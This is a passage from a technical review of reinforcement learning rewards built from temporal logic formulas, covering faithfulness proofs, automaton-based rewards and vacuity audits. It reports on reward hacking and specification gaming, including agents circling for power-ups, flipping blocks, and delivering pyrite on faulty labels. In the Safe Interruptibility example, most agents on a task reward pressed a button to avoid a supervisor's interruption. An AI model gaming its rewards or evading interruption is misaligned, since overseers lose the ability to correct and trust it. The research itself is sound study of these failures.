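TGPO, a method by Meng and colleagues, chooses in advance when each part of the task will happen. In "eventually[0,10] (*shelf* and eventually[0,10] *dock*)", it replaces each "eventually" with a time variable, so the robot must be at the shelf at time τ and at the dock at time τ + τ′, with both τ and τ′ between 0 and 10. If τ is 4 and τ′ is 5, the robot must be at the shelf at 4 seconds and at the dock at 9. An "always" clause becomes a constraint over a known period, and an "until" clause becomes a subgoal with a constraint that lasts until the subgoal's chosen time.

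The agent's state then needs to include only the current time, the number of subgoals it has reached, and flags for any constraint it has broken or any stay it has begun. The agent receives the distance reward, the constraint penalty, and bonuses for reaching each subgoal and for completing the task.

TGPO chooses the times by sampling timetables at random, favouring those for which the learner estimates a high future reward. These estimates are poor early in training, and relying on them alone gave a success rate of 53.8 per cent on the simplest environment, compared with 80.3 per cent for purely random timetables. The full method mixes random timetables, favoured ones and the best from earlier training, and it succeeded 89.0 per cent of the time.

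Another experiment in the same environment isolates the effect of memory, which those with STL reward machines don't. All agents had the same combination of rewards. Those without added memory succeeded in 11.4 per cent of tests. Adding the current time raised this to 47.5 per cent, and adding the flags as well raised it to 84.6 per cent.

The timetable also makes the agent's options visible. A simulated four-legged robot had to visit two regions in either order while avoiding a third. The estimates showed two separate groups of promising timetables, one for each order, and the same policy could carry out both. In the tests, the agent chose its timetable only at the start, but a warehouse robot held up by a person might need a new one halfway. Meng and colleagues tried at most five unknown times per formula and suggest that formulas with "or" would need extra variables to select a branch.

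### Staying inside a moving region

Jagabathula and colleagues call their moving region a tube, and staying inside it guarantees that a trajectory satisfies the formula. If the region is a ball, the reward at time t is

k × (radius at time t − distance from the centre at time t),

where k is a positive constant. With k = 1 and a radius of 0.5 metres, a robot 0.2 metres from the centre earns 0.3, and one 0.6 metres away earns −0.1.

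When a formula allows alternatives, the program that computes the tube also has to choose between them. In one task, a simulated spacecraft could pass through either of two separate regions, so the program had to pick one for the tube to lead through. The tube also can't account for where people will walk unless someone predicts their movements beforehand.

| Task | Duration of task | Computing the tube | Training |
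|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 35 s | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart and pole | 20 s | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | 15 s | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

The paper shows example trajectories that satisfy the three formulas but gives no satisfaction rates. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when it had to stay within a target region. Leaving the tube doesn't necessarily break the rule, but the guarantee no longer holds. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail outright at the boundary, but acknowledge that even a brief excursion could cause a collision.

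### Running totals

Adalat and Belardinelli use a version of LTL for finite traces in which each basic statement has a value from 0 to 1. "And" and "or" work as in STL robustness, but "not" subtracts the value from 1. Their quantitative reward monitor is an automaton with registers that store running results, such as the highest value so far for an "eventually" clause. It gives a reward at every step, and its size grows in proportion to the formula's size. If a safety clause fails, the reward is zero or a penalty for the rest of the run, so later success can't make up for the violation.

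In the published definition, the agent's state includes the automaton's state but not the registers. The same action in the same state can therefore receive different rewards, as with plain robustness rewards. Adding the registers to the agent's observations would fix this.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 small environments. They scored task completion from 0 to 100 per cent, based on how much of the task the agent had done when an episode ended.

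| Environment | Hand-written | True or false | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by less than three percentage points. It beat the hand-written reward in three, once by only 0.1 points. The gains were largest where closeness to the goal was a good guide to progress. In small grids, straight-line distance ignores walls and can lead the agent into dead ends.

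These scores average over all of training, so they measure how fast an agent learned as well as how good it became. They can also favour the quantitative monitor. For the cart and pole, task completion is the average of position and balance, the same two quantities that the monitor rewards.

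## When the highest reward does not satisfy the formula

An agent can exploit differences between a temporal logic formula and the reward built from it, even though researchers turned to temporal logic partly to stop agents from exploiting badly designed rewards. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) presents temporal logic as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer didn't want. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

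*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) compares a proxy reward, which the agent receives in training, with the true reward. It calls the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy return but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. The pair is not hackable if the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, since no change of policy can then raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

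In this section, the true objective is the probability of satisfying the formula. A reward is faithful if maximising it also maximises that probability. Faithfulness concerns only the best policies, while unhackability concerns every change of policy, and neither guarantees the other. The proxy for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a robot can maximise it while skipping the kitchen and miss the highest true return. A faithful reward can also be hackable. Suppose three policies earn returns of 1, 2 and 3 and satisfy the formula in 20, 10 and 90 per cent of runs. The reward is faithful, but an agent that moves from the first policy to the second and stops there earns more reward while satisfying the formula less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies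 equally.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires that a translation from formulas to rewards be faithful for every possible set of transition probabilities, because the designer doesn't know the real ones.

### A good average with frequent failures

Suppose a robot's only rule is to stay at least half a metre from people. If it drives along the wall, it always passes people at 0.6 metres, so every run has a robustness of 0.1. On the main route, the closest person is 1.5 metres away in half of the runs, giving a robustness of 1.0, and 0.3 metres away in the other half, giving −0.2. The mean robustness is 0.1 along the wall and 0.4 on the main route. An agent that maximises expected robustness therefore picks the main route, even though it breaks the rule half the time.

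For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues chose not to maximise expected robustness and used it only to evaluate their agents. It can mislead even in evaluation, because they count negative scores as zero, which would raise the main route's average to 0.5. The satisfaction rates they also report would reveal the problem.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove that a high mean score guarantees a minimum probability of satisfying the formula. In its simplest form, their lower bound is the mean score divided by the highest possible score. It holds because failed runs add at most zero to the mean and successful runs add at most the highest score. If the highest possible score here is 1.0, the bound is 40 per cent for the main route, which actually satisfies the formula 50 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent for the wall, which always satisfies it. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the routes in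 the wrong order.

The conflict disappears if every action has a predictable outcome, because the agent can then choose the highest-scoring run, which satisfies the formula if any run has a positive score. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a version of this for their reward, which also includes a penalty for time spent in violation. Their proof requires some run to have a positive total after the penalty. However, they apply the penalty to every safety clause throughout the run, even if the specification needs the clause only at the start. A robot that must avoid the aisle until it has delivered a parcel, and then fetch a trolley from the aisle, would be penalised while fetching the trolley, so a run that follows the specification could have a negative total.

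The direct fix is to give a reward of 1 to a run that satisfies the formula and 0 to any other, so that the mean reward equals the satisfaction probability, but rewards then become rare again. A compromise is to clip scores to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. The wall then averages 0.1 and the main route 0. Clipping ranks policies correctly if every run's original score has an absolute value of at least 0.1, but scores closer to zero can still distort the ranking.

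### Positive scores for failed runs

Smoothing can make a reward favour failure even when nothing is random. Suppose the robot has to reach the shelf at some point, but stays 0.05 metres outside the limit for all ten readings. The exact score is −0.05. Log-sum-exp with β = 10 adds ln(10)/10, which raises the score to about 0.18, so the robot receives a positive reward even though it violated the "eventually" requirement.

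The smoothed score also ranks runs incorrectly. If the ranking were correct, the wrong sign wouldn't matter. A run that reaches the shelf once, with a margin of 0.1, and is at least a metre outside the limit at the other nine readings has a smoothed score of about 0.10. The learner therefore gets more reward for hovering outside the limit than for a brief successful visit.

Subtracting the largest possible error, 0.23, from every score would guarantee that any run with a positive score had succeeded. This would help a monitor but not the learner, since both runs lose the same amount. Raising β helps the learner. From about β = 16 the successful run scores higher than the hovering run, and from about β = 47 the hovering run's score is negative. With a thousand readings instead of ten, β must be about 139 to get the sign right, and the gradient then reaches only a few moments of the run. The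 other repair is to use a sound score.

There is little evidence that trained agents exploit this. In Singh and Saha's comparison, the hopper trained on log-sum-exp was never safe, but false positives probably don't explain this, because the score there could be too low by more than it could be too high. Their best results came from a different score that is also unsound.

### Waiting beside the shelf

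Extra rewards for getting close to a goal can make an agent avoid finishing. Suppose the rule is "eventually *shelf*", and the run ends with a reward of 10 when the robot reaches the shelf. To help it learn, the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends within a metre of the shelf without reaching it. The discount factor is 0.99, and the robot is already one move away from the shelf.

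| Behaviour | Final reward only | With 1 per step nearby | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Wait 50 steps, then finish | 6.05 | 45.5 | 5.05 |
| Never finish | 0 | 100 | −1 |

With the extra reward, waiting forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ⋯ = 100, so the best policy never satisfies the formula. A final reward above 100 would fix this, but the threshold rises with the discount factor and would be 1,000 at 0.999.

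Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in a 1999 paper that Varnai and Dimarogonas cite. It works for any discount factor. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each step. Here Φ is 1 within a metre of the shelf, and 0 elsewhere and after the run ends. Each step of waiting near the shelf now lowers the reward by 0.01, since 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01.

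To see why this can't change the ranking, add up the discounted extra rewards over a run of N steps:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + ⋯ + γ^(N−1)(γΦ_N − Φ_(N−1)) = γ^N Φ_N − Φ₀.

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ₀ is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, here −1. In an endless run, γ^N Φ_N shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded.

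If a time limit stops the run while the robot is near the shelf and the designer hasn't set the final potential to zero, the robot keeps a reward of γ^N for being there. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use this leftover term deliberately. Their main potential is robustness, so the leftover term is the final robustness, which they want the agent to maximise. They set the final value of their second potential, which tracks progress on hidden clauses, to zero so that it doesn't affect the ranking.

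Some of the agents that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained also loitered near region A. Moving on to region B would have earned them more reward, so they failed because training got stuck, not because the reward favoured the wrong policy.

### Two chargers and a Rabin automaton

For tasks that never end, an automaton reward has to depend on what happens infinitely often. Sadigh and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2014 using a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of transition sets, one "bad" and one "good" in each pair. The automaton accepts a trace that, for at least one pair, takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. The designer picks a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for some pair, a large enough penalty and a discount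 factor close enough to 1 ensure that every policy that maximises the reward does so too.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) disproved this with a four-cell world. In warehouse terms, the robot must never enter the aisle and must eventually stay forever at either the left charger or the right charger. In each cell it can rest or go.

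| Place | Where "go" leads |
|---|---|
| Start | left charger with probability p, right charger with probability 1 − p |
| Left charger | start with probability p, aisle with probability 1 − p |
| Right charger | aisle with probability p, start with probability 1 − p |

A robot that goes once and then rests satisfies the formula with certainty. But the designer has to pick a pair before training, and each pair stands for one charger. If the designer picks the left charger's pair, every step at the right charger counts as bad. A robot that ends up there earns more reward by going again, at the risk of entering the aisle.

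Let x be its chance of reaching the left charger from the start. It gets there directly with probability p. Otherwise it lands on the right, and from there it returns to the start with probability 1 − p, so x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). By the same reasoning, the right pair gives 1/(1 + p). If p is one half, both chances are 2/3. A policy that never fails exists, but neither reward selects it, however large the rewards and penalties are.

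The reward also fails in the paper's second counterexample, which has only one pair, because it depends on how often good transitions occur. Suppose one policy is certain to make a good transition every ten steps, while another has a 50 per cent chance of making one at every step and a 50 per cent chance of never making any. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second policy earns more reward even though it fails half the time. For a single pair, a better reward solves this problem, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives one that uses discounting.

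With several pairs, a better reward may not exist. Suppose a robot makes one trip after another from a junction, and must eventually stop visiting either the left bay or the right bay. The automaton is in the same state whenever the robot is back at the junction, so a left trip always earns the same amount, a, and a right trip always earns b. A coin toss at the start picks one bay, and the robot can then either visit only that bay or alternate between the two. Alternating breaks the rule and earns an average of (a + b)/2 per trip. Always going left earns more than alternating only if a is larger than b, and always going right earns more only if b is larger than a, so no reward makes the robot prefer to follow the rule in both cases.

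*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general argument. If a reward ranked policies correctly, reversing its sign would train an agent to break the rule as often as possible. With discounted or average rewards, some best policy always makes the same choice in the same state. But a robot that always makes the same choice at the junction visits only one bay, which satisfies the rule, so no such reward can rank policies correctly. The result applies to rewards that use no memory beyond the automaton's own states. If the state also recorded the last bay visited, for example, the designer could penalise every switch.

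### Committing to a guess

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues proposed fixing this with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has two parts, and all the accepting transitions are in the second. The agent moves the automaton from the first part to the second by making a guess, which leaves no further choices in the automaton. For the two chargers, the guess is "left from now on" or "right from now on", and it can't be changed. Because guessing is one of the agent's actions, the agent can move once, see where it has landed and then guess. Only some of these automata are suitable, because the agent must be able to guess well without knowing the future.

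The reward also changes. Each accepting transition now ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, where the designer chooses ζ between 0 and 1, and the agent earns 1 if the run ends this way. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to earn the reward, however long that takes. If a run has only k of them, its chance of earning the reward is 1 − ζ^k, which approaches zero as ζ approaches 1. The policy with an accepting transition every ten steps now earns 1, and the gamble earns 0.5.

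Hahn and colleagues prove that this reward is faithful if ζ is close enough to 1, specifically if (1 − ζ) × f is smaller than δ. Here f is the largest average number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 20 and δ is 0.1, ζ has to be above 0.995. The designer usually knows neither f nor δ, but if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ works in theory.

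In another experiment, theory and practice differed. A learner had to choose between two chains of states. The first, misleading chain had accepting transitions along the way but none at its end, while the second had them only at its end. With 20 accepting transitions, the misleading chain earns the reward with a probability of more than 99.999 per cent when ζ is 0.5, and 18 per cent when ζ is 0.99. When ζ was low, the learner rated both chains equally after 20,000 episodes, and its policy satisfied the formula only half the time. As ζ increased, this rose abruptly to 100 per cent.

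### Discounting without penalising patience

A ζ close to 1 makes the reward arrive late. With ζ = 0.99, a run has an average of 100 accepting transitions before it ends, which takes 1,000 steps if one occurs every ten steps. Ordinary discounting then gives the wrong policy the higher return again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reliable policy's return is about 0.09 and the gamble's is about 0.25.

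In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) instead reward the agent at every accepting transition and discount only at those transitions. The rewards count as 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, no matter how many steps separate them. The reliable policy's return is 1/(1 − ζ) = 100 and the gamble's is 50. A policy's return is always 1/(1 − ζ) times its chance of ending with the reward in the earlier scheme, so the two schemes rank policies identically, but this one gives the learner feedback much sooner.

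The theory behind the STL reward machine uses a similar idea, with a discount factor of 1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere. With r = 0.01, waiting 100 steps outside an accepting location reduces later rewards by only 1 per cent. But Bozkurt and colleagues used 0.99 everywhere in their experiments for simplicity, so the same wait reduces later rewards by 63 per cent. The experiments had good satisfaction rates, but they didn't test the theory's discounting scheme.

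No single discount factor works in every environment, even for "eventually *dock*". Suppose reaching the dock earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A one-step route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has an expected return of 0.891, while a 12-step route that always succeeds has a return of 0.886. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case but fail if the safe route were long enough. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* proves that no reward machine with discounted rewards can be faithful in every environment, either for reaching a goal or for avoiding danger.

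*Mungojerrie* (2021), which describes a software tool that offers several of the published schemes, warns that one may produce suboptimal policies and says the others are faithful. The scheme with ζ is faithful only if ζ is set high enough.

### Rewards averaged over an endless run

Average reward, the long-run reward per step, doesn't favour early rewards, so it suits endless tasks better. But it ignores anything that happens only finitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the car's movements, a car that makes the visit and then idles forever has the same average as one that only ever idles. Either both have the highest average or neither does, so the reward can't be faithful. A reward machine fixes this by counting the visits and giving a reward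 of 1 per step only while the count is one.

The paper proves that a faithful reward machine of this kind exists for every LTL formula. The machine records which transitions the agent has seen, and looks for a set of states in which the agent could stay forever and satisfy the formula. A robot that has to keep returning to the dock could stay in such a set and still violate the formula by never leaving the corridor. The machine therefore prescribes one action in each state of the set and gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows these actions. If the agent deviates, it gets no reward until it discovers a new transition.

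The guarantee goes beyond faithfulness, because a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best. The designer doesn't need to know any probabilities. But the agent must observe its state fully, and there must be finitely many states and actions. The machine can also be enormous, because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen. With 50 possible transitions, there are about 10¹⁵ such sets. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, the machine can be about as small as the automaton. (Faithfulness also doesn't say how long learning will take, which is a separate problem.)

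Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate a smaller class of formulas, for agents that learn in one run without resets. These are absolute liveness formulas, which mean the same with "eventually" in front. "Always eventually *dock*" qualifies, but "always *clear*" doesn't. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, with limited exceptions. Pairing the environment with an automaton can break this condition, because some automaton states can't be reached again once left. The method therefore uses reward machines built to preserve it. In their tests, it reliably learned the best policies, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

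These assumptions exclude the rule about keeping half a metre from people. A designer could turn it into an absolute liveness formula, "eventually always *clear*", but a robot could then satisfy the formula after hitting any number of people, as long as it always keeps its distance from some point on.

### Proofs and trained agents

The proofs that averaging, Rabin pairs and discounting can cause failures all use small constructed examples. One example is enough to show that a reward isn't faithful, but it doesn't show how often trained agents run into the problem.

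Most experimental evidence of reward hacking comes from rewards that are not based on logic. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. Those proxies were designed to study hacking, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often hacking occurs with rewards built from formulas.

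Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's results suggest that weak learning signals are currently a bigger problem. They trained 20 agents with each method for two million steps and measured how often each agent satisfied the specification. Their own method starts with parts of the specification and works up to the whole.

| Reward | Two goals in order | Repeated visits | Grid with obstacles | Open plane with hazards |
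|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, parts first | 100% | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| Robustness alone | 100% | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| 1 for completing the task | 2% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Limit-deterministic automaton | 95% | 40% | 45% | 14% |

The last two rewards are closer to being faithful than robustness is, but agents trained on them usually satisfied the specification less often. In the plane with hazards, agents trained on robustness alone never succeeded, but neither did agents trained on the reward for completing the task, so they probably failed because learning was difficult. Aksaray and colleagues also found that agents trained on expected robustness satisfied the formula more often than agents trained on satisfaction probability.

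These experiments give little evidence of what happens when a strong learner trains for much longer. The movements in Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's two worlds appear predictable, in which case maximising robustness and satisfying the formula don't conflict. A better test would use an environment with random outcomes, where the two objectives have different optimal policies, and would track return and satisfaction rate throughout a long training run. Reward hacking would then show up as a rising return with a falling satisfaction rate.

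## When satisfying the formula misses the intention

A robot trained on a reward that matches its formula exactly can satisfy the formula on every run and still not do what the formula's author wanted. Part of the formula may never have applied, the author may have left out a rule that seemed too obvious to write down, or the detector that produces the labels may have reported something that didn't happen.

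### Clauses that do no work

"Always (*request* implies eventually *grant*)" holds on any trace without a request. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures how often it happens in trained agents. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula adds a rule about two marked cells, *act* and *reset*:

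eventually *goal* and always (not *hole*) and always (*act* implies eventually *reset*).

Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One passes through *act* and later through *reset*, and the other never enters *act*. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To check whether a run needed *reset* to satisfy the formula, the audit replaces *reset* with "false" and evaluates the same run again. The last clause then amounts to "always (not *act*)". The route through *act* fails this stronger formula, so it needed *reset* to satisfy the original. The other route still passes, so it did not need *reset*.

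A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs in which the clause had no effect on whether the formula was satisfied. A policy that never succeeds has no score. Since the map may make a clause irrelevant, the audit also computes an environmental floor, which is the lowest vacuity score any policy can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is zero, because an agent can succeed by the route through both cells and does not have to avoid *act*.

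The test provides little information about plain prohibitions. Strengthening "always (not *hole*)" means treating every cell as a hole. No run can satisfy that version, so the test counts the clause as mattering in every successful run. The audit treats such clauses as sanity checks.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and compared each agent's vacuity score with the average for other agents that did about equally well. The table's last column isn't in the paper but follows from its figures, because each agent here takes a single route and so scores either 0 or 1.

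| Reward | Mean difference in vacuity (95% interval) | Agents that avoided *act* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for satisfying the formula | +0.237 (0.145 to 0.325) | 44 of 50 |
| The same, with potential-based shaping | −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060) | 24 of 50 |
| Task reward only | −0.073 (−0.190 to 0.033) | 28 of 49 |

One agent trained on the task reward didn't satisfy the formula. Shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, so it can only have affected which of several equally good routes the agents learned. Satisfaction rates and task rewards alone would have shown no difference between the first two groups.

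### Six explanations for a result

FrozenLake is the only test case in which the choice of reward changed a clause's role among equally successful agents. Bacchiani sorts the results into six regimes:

| Regime | Finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful agents differ in vacuity, depending on their reward | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The clause has the same role under every reward | Taxi: every agent avoids the state that would require a maintenance visit |
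| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but not with the reward | OfficeWorld: about half the agents fetch coffee first and half fetch mail first |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | Water tank: the best policy for the task reward breaks the rules more often |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to teach a satisfying policy, or do so unreliably | A 9 × 9 grid with bombs |
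| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause is not a valid experiment | Most clauses in published formulas |

The rewards differed most in whether agents learned to satisfy the formula. On the grid with bombs, none of the 28 agents trained on the task reward satisfied it, and none of the 28 rewarded only for satisfying it did either, even in checks of up to one and two million episodes. With shaping, all 28 did. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, all 11 agents trained with shaping satisfied the formula, and none of those trained on the other two rewards did. In a world where gold lies near a bottle of whisky that makes the agent's movements unreliable, 27 of 50 agents trained on the task reward learned to satisfy the formula every time, compared with all 50 for each of the other rewards, though longer training closed that gap.

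The invariance label applies when the floor shows that the environment fixes the clause's role, but also when all the trained agents behave alike, so the label alone doesn't establish that the environment is responsible. The Taxi result comes from five agents per reward, and the fact that all 15 avoid the maintenance state doesn't prove that the map forces them to.

All these worlds are small enough for exact calculation. In a larger one, an auditor could still estimate vacuity from sampled runs but would have to approximate the floor.

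### Weakening a clause and retraining

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause, training again and comparing the agents may not reveal whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every run that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weaker one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with certainty. That policy also satisfies the weaker formula with certainty, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. The proof covers a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, with or without the shaping used in the experiments.

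Removing the reset clause from the FrozenLake formula leaves "reach the goal and avoid the holes". Both eight-move routes are optimal with or without the clause, so an agent may take the same route either way. Bacchiani adds that if two agents do differ, the difference may be due only to tie-breaking. That is a fair warning about a single pair of agents, but if 50 agents trained with the clause consistently behaved differently from 50 trained without it, the clause would have to be the cause, since nothing else changed.

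Many weakenings fail for the simpler reason that another weakening produces the same formula. Replacing *act* with "false" makes the reset clause trivially true, and so does replacing *reset* with "true", so retraining can't show which of the two words mattered. Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for such problems, made up of 149 formulas from a project called DeepLTL and 24 reward machine tasks. They contain 4,526 places where a part could be weakened. In 3,482 of these, the weakening produces the same formula as another one, and in 1,297 the whole formula can't do without the part (some places have both problems). Only 631, or 14 per cent, pass the screen.

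To check that the comparison can work, Bacchiani trained 50 agents on a formula that requires a visit to *act* and 50 on one that forbids it. No run satisfies both formulas, so the theorem doesn't apply. The groups' movements differed by 0.618 on a statistical measure of distance, above the threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance. This was an easy case, because agents that satisfy opposite formulas have to behave differently.

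### When avoiding the trigger is the right choice

A rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow" holds vacuously if A never happens, and the formula doesn't specify whether its author would welcome that. A robot that never spills anything vacuously satisfies "whenever the robot spills something, it must fetch a mop," and this is the behaviour the author wants. But a robot can also vacuously satisfy "whenever someone requests a parcel, the robot must deliver it within ten minutes" by parking out of earshot, which makes it useless. An author who wants the robot to be available has to add a clause, such as one requiring it to visit the request counter every five minutes.

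Agents can also exploit exceptions to a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for behaviour that formally complies with a norm but defeats its purpose through a loophole, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. If the warehouse rule about distance lapsed during a fire alarm, a robot trying to save time could set off the alarm and then ignore the required distance without breaking the rule.

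When agents are otherwise equal, Bacchiani advises choosing, or retraining towards, the one that exercises the clause. Under the mop rule, this would favour a robot that spills things. Bacchiani also suggests test scenarios that force the trigger, which is better advice. An engineer can start the robot next to a spill and watch what it does. This test is useful even when avoiding spills is the right behaviour, because the robot will eventually spill something, and if it never did so in training, it has had little chance to learn how to respond.

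### Rules nobody wrote down

The warehouse rule protects people but not property. Suppose a trolley of glass bottles blocks the aisle. If the robot pushes through, it reaches the shelf at time 4, stays clear of everyone and scores 0.2. If it goes round, it arrives two seconds late and gets a negative score, so a reward faithful to the rule would train it to push through and break the bottles.

One of Bacchiani's test cases comes close to testing what happens when a formula lacks a clause. In Safe Interruptibility, a small world from a DeepMind collection that exposes badly specified tasks, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal, but the agent can prevent this by pressing a button. The formula is "eventually *goal* and always (not *button*)". Of 50 agents trained on the task reward, which doesn't include the button, 47 pressed it, while none of the 100 agents trained on the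 formula did. Those 100 agents satisfied the formula half the time, the best possible result without the button. If the formula had been only "eventually *goal*", agents could have satisfied it more often by pressing the button.

When Li and colleagues proposed robustness rewards for robot arms in 2016, they presented the method partly as an answer to reward hacking. Their example was an office robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up and may therefore learn to make messes first. The formula "eventually always *clean*" removes that incentive, because the robot gains nothing by making a new mess. But "always (*mess* implies eventually *clean*)" also sounds reasonable, and a robot that keeps making messes and cleaning them up satisfies it, so the logic helps only if the designer picks the right formula. The experiments couldn't test whether the method prevents reward hacking, because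 they judged each policy by its robustness, which is calculated from the formula and can't show that a clause is missing.

The claim holds for errors in turning a rule into a reward, such as badly chosen weights, but not for behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. An STL formula requiring the bottom face to reach that height would also have accepted the flip. A better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues note that such criteria are easy to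 miss, and that a stronger learning algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would not.

### Rewards for events that did not happen

Even a complete formula can fail if its labels are wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* with a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. Four cells on the far side of a grid contain gold. Two nearer cells contain iron pyrite, which looks like gold but is worthless, and the robot's detector gives one of these cells a 60 per cent chance of containing gold.

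Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and each move subtracts 0.05, as in an earlier version of the task. Suppose also that the pyrite trip takes six moves and the gold trip takes ten. If the reward machine accepts any label with a probability of at least 50 per cent, the pyrite trip earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the gold trip earns 0.5. The robot learns to deliver pyrite, and the formula holds on every recorded trace. With correct labels, the pyrite trip would earn −0.3.

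In the experiments, Li and colleagues calculated the training rewards from the true labels, so the robot could get no reward for pyrite. But its memory of its progress still came from the detector. Robots that treated the detector's output as correct often dug in the nearby pyrite cell and then went straight to the depot.

The remedy of keeping a probability for each state of the reward machine can also fail, because the calculation may count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a robot digs in a cell with a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. After one dig, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. If the calculation treats a second dig in the same cell as independent evidence, the belief rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs it is 0.97. The belief should stay at 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and digging again doesn't change that. Robots with this kind of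 memory learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

Two other tasks produced similar behaviour. A delivery vehicle with only a forward-facing camera drove backwards through a junction, so it couldn't see the traffic light and had no record of running a red one. A cleaning robot often stayed in the hallway instead of entering the kitchen. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) analyse a version of this task in which each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already. After t steps outside, the robot's belief that somebody has washed the dishes is 1 − (2/3)^t, which passes 98 per cent at the tenth step, although the correct probability is still one in three.

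The 2024 paper's remedy is a neural network that predicts the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated digs in one cell don't add evidence. Agents using this network did about as well as agents with perfect labels. Outside the mining task, the network learned from 2,000 correctly labelled episodes, which may contain few examples of an important event if that event is rare. Each new reward machine also needs its own network.

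### How accurate is accurate enough?

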